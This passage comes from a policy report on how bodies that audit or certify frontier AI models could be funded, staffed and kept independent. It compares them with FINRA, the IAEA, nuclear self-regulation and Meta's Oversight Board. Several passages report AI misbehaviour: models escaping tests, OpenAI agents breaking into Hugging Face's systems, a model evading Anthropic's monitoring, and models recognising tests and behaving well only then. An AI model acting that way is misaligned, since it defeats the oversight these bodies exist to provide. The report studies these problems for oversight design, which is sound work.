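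The plan would make the new authority a private body like FINRA, but without compulsory membership or a public supervisor. A broker that leaves FINRA generally loses the right to deal with the public. An AI company could leave the new authority and still sell its models, although it would lose a good deal of goodwill and perhaps some cautious customers.

A body with fewer members also depends more on each one for funding. FINRA's 3,200 firms each pay an average of 0.03% of its income, although large firms pay much more. If three companies split the new authority's costs equally, each would pay a third, and any of them could put the authority in financial crisis by leaving. The OPCW has had to pause operations because of a smaller shortfall.

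### Can AI companies regulate themselves?

Expertise is a good argument for letting industry bodies try to assess AI. Most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them, and the Council on Foreign Relations calls such talent the scarcest resource for an oversight body. An industry body can also pay competitive salaries and change a test within weeks, while JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, took years to produce its first standard.

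Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, also argues that the White House could dismiss any official who ran a new AI regulator. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court gave the president control over every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. The SEC forced out the audit board's chair in July 2025, which suggests that such dismissals are a realistic worry. The ruling also weakens the case for copying FINRA exactly, since the president now controls the SEC.

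Gadinis prefers the model of international accounting standards. The accounting profession began writing these standards in 1973 through what Gadinis calls a club. The SEC refused to recognise them until the club changed, and in 2001 a new board took over. Its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. AI companies could pay for a similar board without controlling it, and independent auditors would check each company against the board's standards.

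But the accounting board has not always resisted pressure. In October 2008, as bank losses grew, European leaders threatened to change its rules themselves. Within days, the board skipped its usual public consultation and let banks reclassify some assets and avoid reporting further losses on them. The history also supports a role for government, because the club reformed only when a regulator with power over a large market demanded it.

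American nuclear operators offer the most encouraging example of self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they fund and which inspects and grades every plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees attributed its strength to shared risk, since another accident anywhere could have shut down the whole industry. AI companies may be in a similar position if a disaster at one of them would lead to harsh laws for all of them.

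Even so, the nuclear institute needed the backing of a regulator. It criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years to little effect. The company replaced its leaders only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987, when inspectors learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. Nuclear companies also rarely competed for customers, so a slow, careful plant did not lose business to a faster one. AI companies compete hard, and the first to release a model can gain a lot from a lead of a few weeks.

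The American chemical industry's trade association started a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after the disaster at Bhopal in India, and made it a condition of membership. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members had cut their toxic emissions more slowly than other chemical companies. The programme then had no outside audits or penalties, so heavy polluters could join and benefit from the reputation of cleaner members. An AI authority that certified its founders and could not punish them could have the same problem.

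Critics of the new authority include Bill Gates, who said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid for ratings before 2008. It also doubts that allies would accept an American industry body as a judge of international standards, or that the public would trust a body that tests for cyberattacks but ignores jobs and privacy.

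Its own proposal is to separate three tasks. Only neutral funders would pay for defining "safe". Companies would pay for testing equipment that every evaluator could use. Evaluation would have its own structure and finances. This puts industry money where it does the least harm, but neutral funders still have to be found, and legislatures have often treated small technical offices as easy places to save money.

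The companies' authority could still do some good without government backing. Rivals can gain from sharing incident reports and test methods, as airlines do, and an auditor would find common standards easier to apply than each company's own. The authority would be much less reliable in judging whether one of its three founders should hold back a profitable model, because that decision needs a judge the founders cannot outvote or stop paying.

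### Evaluators inside the companies

Since September 2026, outside evaluators have also worked inside AI companies. Evaluators with access to a company's offices and systems can examine things that pre-release tests miss, such as how employees use an unreleased model or what happens when a monitoring system raises an alarm. This matters because a model can cause harm before its release, for example by escaping from a test.

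The arrangement resembles the FAA's use of Boeing employees but improves on it because another organisation pays the evaluator, so a manager at the AI company cannot cut the evaluator's salary or lay the evaluator off. The company can still withdraw the evaluator's login, and an evaluator who shares an office with its engineers for months is at risk of capture. The terms of the contract are therefore very important, especially who can end it early and whether the evaluator needs permission to publish.

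METR, a non-profit in California that tests frontier models, has tried to keep its funding separate from its access to those models. It relies on donations and has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of models and computing credits. Gadinis reports that in spring 2026 it had access to unreleased models at four companies at once for a month. Some of METR's donors were already worried about the dangers of AI, but a donor who wants alarming results is less of a threat to METR's access than a company that dislikes such results.

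In October 2026 METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

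METR's review is good evidence that an evaluator can publicly criticise a company it depends on for access. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but rejected much of its reasoning. This is more useful than a pass or a fail because it shows that the same safeguards may not be enough for a more capable model. But METR cannot make Anthropic improve its methods, and Anthropic could have kept using its models even if the verdict had been worse.

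The public version also leaves out examples that METR did not have permission to print. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There can be good reasons to withhold them, because describing how a model evaded a monitor could help someone repeat it. A government inspector could read the examples in confidence and order fixes. Under a voluntary arrangement, outsiders learn that the monitoring has weaknesses but cannot judge how serious they are or check whether Anthropic has fixed them.

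## What a body certifying AI would cost and how it could be kept independent

An international certifier would need enough money to test the newest models and funders who could not stop paying after an unwelcome verdict. In an early estimate, made in October 2024 after reviewing the budgets of 20 international organisations, Curl put the annual cost of a body that enforced AI standards at $50 million to $500 million, and of one that only summarised the science at $5 million to $50 million.

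Curl suggested that audit fees could provide about $10 million of this, if the 45 or so companies able to build their own large general-purpose models each paid about $200,000. Multiplying those figures gives $9 million, which is 18% of the lowest budget for enforcing standards and less than 2% of the highest, so most of the money would have to come from elsewhere.

### The cost at 2026 prices

A fee of $200,000 would not pay for even a basic audit of a frontier model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates the cost of four levels of assurance, with "very high uncertainty". The lowest level takes several weeks to a few months and costs $300,000 to $600,000. The next costs $1 million or more. The two highest require continuous access and specialised technical checks, and could cost several million dollars a year.

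Computing is a smaller expense. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) estimates that having two frontier models regrade the transcripts of its automated audits cost $9,000 to $17,000. A hundred jobs of that size would cost at most $1.7 million. But a certifier should not expect the bill to shrink. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running standard tests had stayed flat or risen, even though the price of any given level of performance had fallen dramatically.

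The budgets of government testers are another indication of what a certifying body would cost. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year (about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). It also has priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion, which an international body would have to rent or do without. In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

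The American centre had up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed.

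The table shows what an international certifier might spend. The audit prices follow *Frontier AI Auditing*, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous audits of 10 leading developers | $4m each | $40.00m |
| Basic audits of 35 other developers | $450,000 each | $15.75m |
| Repeat tests by a second team | 20% of the cost of the audits | $11.15m |
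| Staff to write standards, audit national regulators and hear appeals | 80 people at $300,000 | $24.00m |
| Computing, security and administration | | $9.10m |
| Total | | $100.00m |

The total depends most on the price of the continuous audits. If each audit cost $8 million, the certifier would need $148 million. Both totals are in the lower part of Curl's range, because this body would examine a few dozen companies and their regulators, while the IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites around the world.

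### Three ways to raise the money

Suppose that the certifier needs $100 million and collects $9 million in audit fees at Curl's price. It then has to find $91 million.

The body could charge member states according to the UN scale of assessments. The United States would owe 22%, or $20.0 million, and China about 20%, or $18.2 million. A country assessed at 1% would owe $910,000, and the poorest members would owe $910 each. These are small sums for governments, but most members have no AI industry and would be paying to check other countries'.

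Dues could instead follow each country's share of AI activity, measured by computing capacity, as shipping dues follow tonnage. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%. The United States would then owe $68.3 million, China $13.7 million, and all other countries together $9.1 million. This formula puts most of the cost on the countries that create most of the work. It also gives them a reason to under-report their chips, so the certifier might have to count the chips before setting dues.

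A compulsory levy on developers would fund the body without taxpayers' money. Koivula and Tlaie suggested in 2025 that leading companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At that rate, three companies that spent $100 billion, $60 billion and $22 billion would pay $50 million, $30 million and $11 million, a total of $91 million. The law would also have to count spending on rented computing, or developers could avoid the levy by leasing data centres instead of building them.

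The formulas that match payment to AI activity also make the certifier depend on very few payers. The next table assumes that the $9 million in fees continues. The last column shows how long a reserve of $50 million, half a year's spending, could replace the lost payments if the two largest payers stopped paying.

| Source of the $91m | Largest payer | Two largest payers | Yearly income left without both | Reserve lasts |
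|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scale | $20.0m | $38.2m | $61.8m | 16 months |
| Share of computing | $68.3m | $81.9m | $18.1m | 7 months |
| Share of computing, with a 25% cap | $22.8m | $45.5m | $54.5m | 13 months |
| Levy on three companies | $50.0m | $80.0m | $20.0m | 7–8 months |

If the United States alone stopped paying, the certifier would lose a fifth of its income on the UN scale and two-thirds on the computing scale. The loss could be larger, because a government that refused to pay might also tell its companies to stop paying fees.

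### What caps, advance payment and reserves can repair

Capping each state's share at 25% would greatly reduce the damage if one state refused to pay. But countries that together have a tenth of the world's computing would then pay half of the dues, or $45.5 million instead of $9.1 million. The formula was chosen to tie a country's dues to its AI activity, and the cap would remove most of that connection.

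The certifier could protect itself against late payments by requiring members to pay a full year before it spends the money. A missed payment would then leave it twelve months to cut costs or find other funds. The IAEA, by contrast, learned in June 2026 that it might run out of cash in August. But members would have to pay for two years at the start, which could discourage them from joining.

A reserve would also keep the certifier running for a time if a payer left, but it could not replace that payer's money permanently. A 10% surcharge on the whole budget would take five years to build up $50 million, so the certifier would be most vulnerable when it was new.

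The certifier could afford to be lenient with members that owe small amounts. Curl describes how CERN, the European physics laboratory, suspended Greece's fees during the country's debt crisis instead of expelling it. If members split costs as they do at the UN, forgiving a country with a 1% share would cost under $1 million. A default by the United States or China would cost much more, and neither could claim to be unable to pay.

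Curl also suggests withholding services such as model evaluations from members that don't pay. If companies needed a certificate to sell their products, this would be a stronger penalty than the loss of a vote, because a developer that refused to pay the levy would get no certificate.

Combining funding formulas seems safer than relying on one. States could pay the $33 million for staff and running costs on the UN scale, and a levy could cover the $67 million for audits and repeat tests. If the United States refused to pay its dues, the body would then lose only about $7 million. Governments could collect the levy wherever a model is sold, so a developer would still owe money in Europe if its home country abolished the charge. This would require several large markets to pass compatible laws, which would be difficult to achieve before the certifier has shown that its tests work.

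### A pooled fund, step by step

A compulsory levy stops companies from refusing to pay, but someone still has to choose the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues proposed a pooled fund for this in November 2026, designed for American private verifiers. It would work as follows:

1. A designation and oversight body decides which organisations may evaluate which kinds of system. An expert in classroom tutoring software, for example, would not automatically qualify to test hacking skills. The body does no evaluations itself.
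2. A separately governed fund administrator collects compulsory fees from companies in advance. A publicly accountable body approves the budget and the fees.
3. Evaluators bid for each job with a plan that names the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need. An independent committee oversees the choice, which compares prices only among bids that are technically good enough. The company may object to a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it cannot choose its evaluator.
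4. If the company and the evaluator disagree about access, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision.
5. The administrator pays at agreed stages, such as when the evaluator finishes collecting data, hands over evidence that others can inspect, and submits the final assessment. The evaluator must have used certified staff and followed the plan, or justified any changes. Pay does not depend on the verdict or on the number of faults.
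6. A protected reserve pays for repeat tests, retests after repairs, and work after an incident. Documented signs of risk release the money, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can block it.

Like the reform in Gujarat, the plan combines outside assignment, central payment and repeat tests. It rightly leaves out the bonus for accuracy. A second team in Gujarat could measure the same chimney, but nobody can measure as reliably whether a model would deceive its users. An evaluator could therefore earn its full fee by faithfully carrying out a poor testing plan. The oversight body is supposed to catch this by reviewing samples of finished work, and repeat tests would also help, so it would be a mistake to save money by keeping the reserve small.

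The design also depends on who appoints the people in charge. The fund administrator has its own governance but operates under the designation body. A government that controlled both could decide who may evaluate and who gets the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one clearinghouse for both accreditation and funding. This might be quicker to set up but would make the problem worse.

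Competitive bidding requires several capable bidders. Britain's AI assurance market had more than 524 companies in 2024, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), but specialised third-party firms were a relatively small part of it. Far fewer companies can test a frontier model. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the institutions in their plan do not exist yet. The researchers also belong to organisations that evaluate AI or promote independent evaluation. Such organisations could benefit from a compulsory fund, although the plan's rules against favouring established evaluators would limit this benefit.

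### Meta's Oversight Board

A company can also give up control of the money it provides without a law requiring it to. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays for an Oversight Board that hears appeals against its decisions to remove or keep posts. Kalkar and colleagues explain that Meta pays through an irrevocable trust, which started with $130 million for six years. The trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and nobody can end a contract early without the consent of trustees who serve fixed terms.

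Members of Meta's Oversight Board are fairly well protected individually, because Meta can't take back money it has given or dismiss a member over a decision. But Meta chooses whether to give more, so the board becomes less secure as the money runs down. The board's power is also limited. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the changes as hasty but could not reverse them.

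An AI certifier with a similar six-year trust would need $600 million at the start. To operate without further payments, it would need an endowment of about $2.5 billion, if it could safely spend 4% a year. That is 2.5% of one year's capital spending by a company that invests $100 billion a year. The largest developers could afford this, but they have little reason to give the money to a body they cannot influence unless governments require it.

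### Models that soon change

A certifier for AI would need more than secure funding to work like EASA or the IAEA. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, whereas leading AI companies release a new model about every two months, according to a figure cited by Kalkar and colleagues. EASA allows five years to certify a large aircraft, but even a few months' audit of an AI model could end after the company had replaced it. Ten developers releasing at that pace would produce 60 models a year, and auditing them at $1 million each would cost $60 million.

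A certifier could instead keep auditors at each leading developer all year. They would check the safeguards that carry over from one model to the next and run a shorter set of tests on each release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes a comparable FDA method for medical devices that contain AI, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer explains in advance what it will change and how it will test the result, and need not apply again for changes within the plan.

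The FDA's approach is a better guide here than EASA's long certification projects, but the FDA has mainly used it for narrow systems. By early 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,250 devices with AI, none of which used generative AI. A new frontier model may have abilities that its developer did not plan, so the certifier would need the power to order a full audit when the short tests found something unexpected.

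### Tests that a model can recognise

Rost points out that recent AI models can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. A model could therefore earn a certificate by behaving well only during the test, a problem that doesn't arise when inspectors weigh uranium. Full access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and training logs does not solve this problem.

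Kalkar and colleagues recommend setting firm requirements only where reliable methods exist, and allowing evaluators to report that the evidence is insufficient. The IAEA's experience supports this, since its Board can report a state without proof that it diverted nuclear material. An AI certifier with the same rule could refuse a certificate without proving that the model was dangerous.

This lesson from the IAEA applies whether or not software resembles uranium. Its drawback is that a careful company could fail only because the science was weak. If evaluators returned "insufficient evidence" for every model, governments would soon ignore them. The certifier would have to limit the rule to a short list of severe dangers and say what evidence would be enough.

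### Evidence inside a few companies

Much of the evidence about a frontier model is on its developer's computers. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions, agreed in advance with OpenAI, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

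Goyal and colleagues then measured whether an auditor could make up for poor access with more data or computing. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied three things: how much of a model's inner workings the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The results differed by task:

- To estimate whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and computing helped more than deeper access. The researchers used 1,650 small models that they had trained themselves.
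- To detect whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to another input, access to the inner workings was decisive. This test used 1,500 small models.
- To detect lies by four large language models, access to a single internal layer, the one closest to the model's output, gave most of the benefit. When the auditor faced new kinds of lies, more access did not always help, but more computing did.

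A company that wants to protect its secrets could therefore offer extra queries or computing for some audits. This exchange works worst for detecting manipulation, which an auditor most needs to do when the company is uncooperative. The first two tests also used models far simpler than any frontier system, so the results show that such exchanges are possible, but not how much extra querying or computing would make up for the secrecy in a real audit.

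Drug regulators have the best answer to companies that withhold information. They do not approve a drug if its manufacturer withholds trial data, so they can wait while the company loses sales. An AI certifier could do the same if its certificate were compulsory, but if the certificate were voluntary, the company could release the model without it.

### Hiring from the companies

A certifier has to hire people whom AI companies also want, but the levy could fund higher pay. Doubling the cost of 80 staff from $300,000 to $600,000 each would add $24 million to a budget of $100 million, which a slightly higher levy rate could cover. Civil-service rules, however, often prevent public bodies from offering such salaries. The House bill for the American centre would also limit how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, although Obernolte wants to remove that cap.

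The British AI Security Institute shows that a public body can still attract good people. Its senior staff include former leaders of teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and early access to new models probably helps attract them. An AI certifier could learn more about recruitment from the institute than from the IAEA or ICAO, which rely on governments to lend them some of their experts.

Hiring assessors from AI companies creates conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees may be unable to sell their shares for some time, and that assessors may later want jobs at the companies they assessed. Kalkar and colleagues would bar people from evaluating a company in which they or their close family hold shares. Rules can do less about friendships and shared opinions. Evaluators and developers often know the same people and worry about the same risks, so an assessment team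 should include people from other fields who might notice what the specialists overlook.

### When the main subjects are the leading states

The IAEA spends most of its inspection effort on countries without nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers that helped create it wanted to stop others from joining them, and accepted much lighter checks on themselves. A body for frontier AI would have to begin with the United States and China.

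*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, including the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international organisation control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The treaty that now limits the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a common interest in restraint. Hatz argues that this history can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show which policies are unlikely to work. The Baruch Plan suggests that China would reject a certifier that it saw as protecting an American lead.

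Certifying national regulation, as ICAO's audits come close to doing, would keep foreign inspectors out of the companies. But it would make the certifier depend on domestic regulators, which may not be independent either. Officials at the American testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports. An international auditor could give such a regulator a poor score but could not make a president respect the regulator's independence.

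Importing countries can act on their own, as China and the EU did when they grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. The EU could likewise require a certificate for any frontier model sold in Europe, wherever its developer is based. But airlines could fly other aircraft while the MAX was grounded, whereas a country whose hospitals, banks and software firms all relied on one American model would find it much harder to turn that model off.
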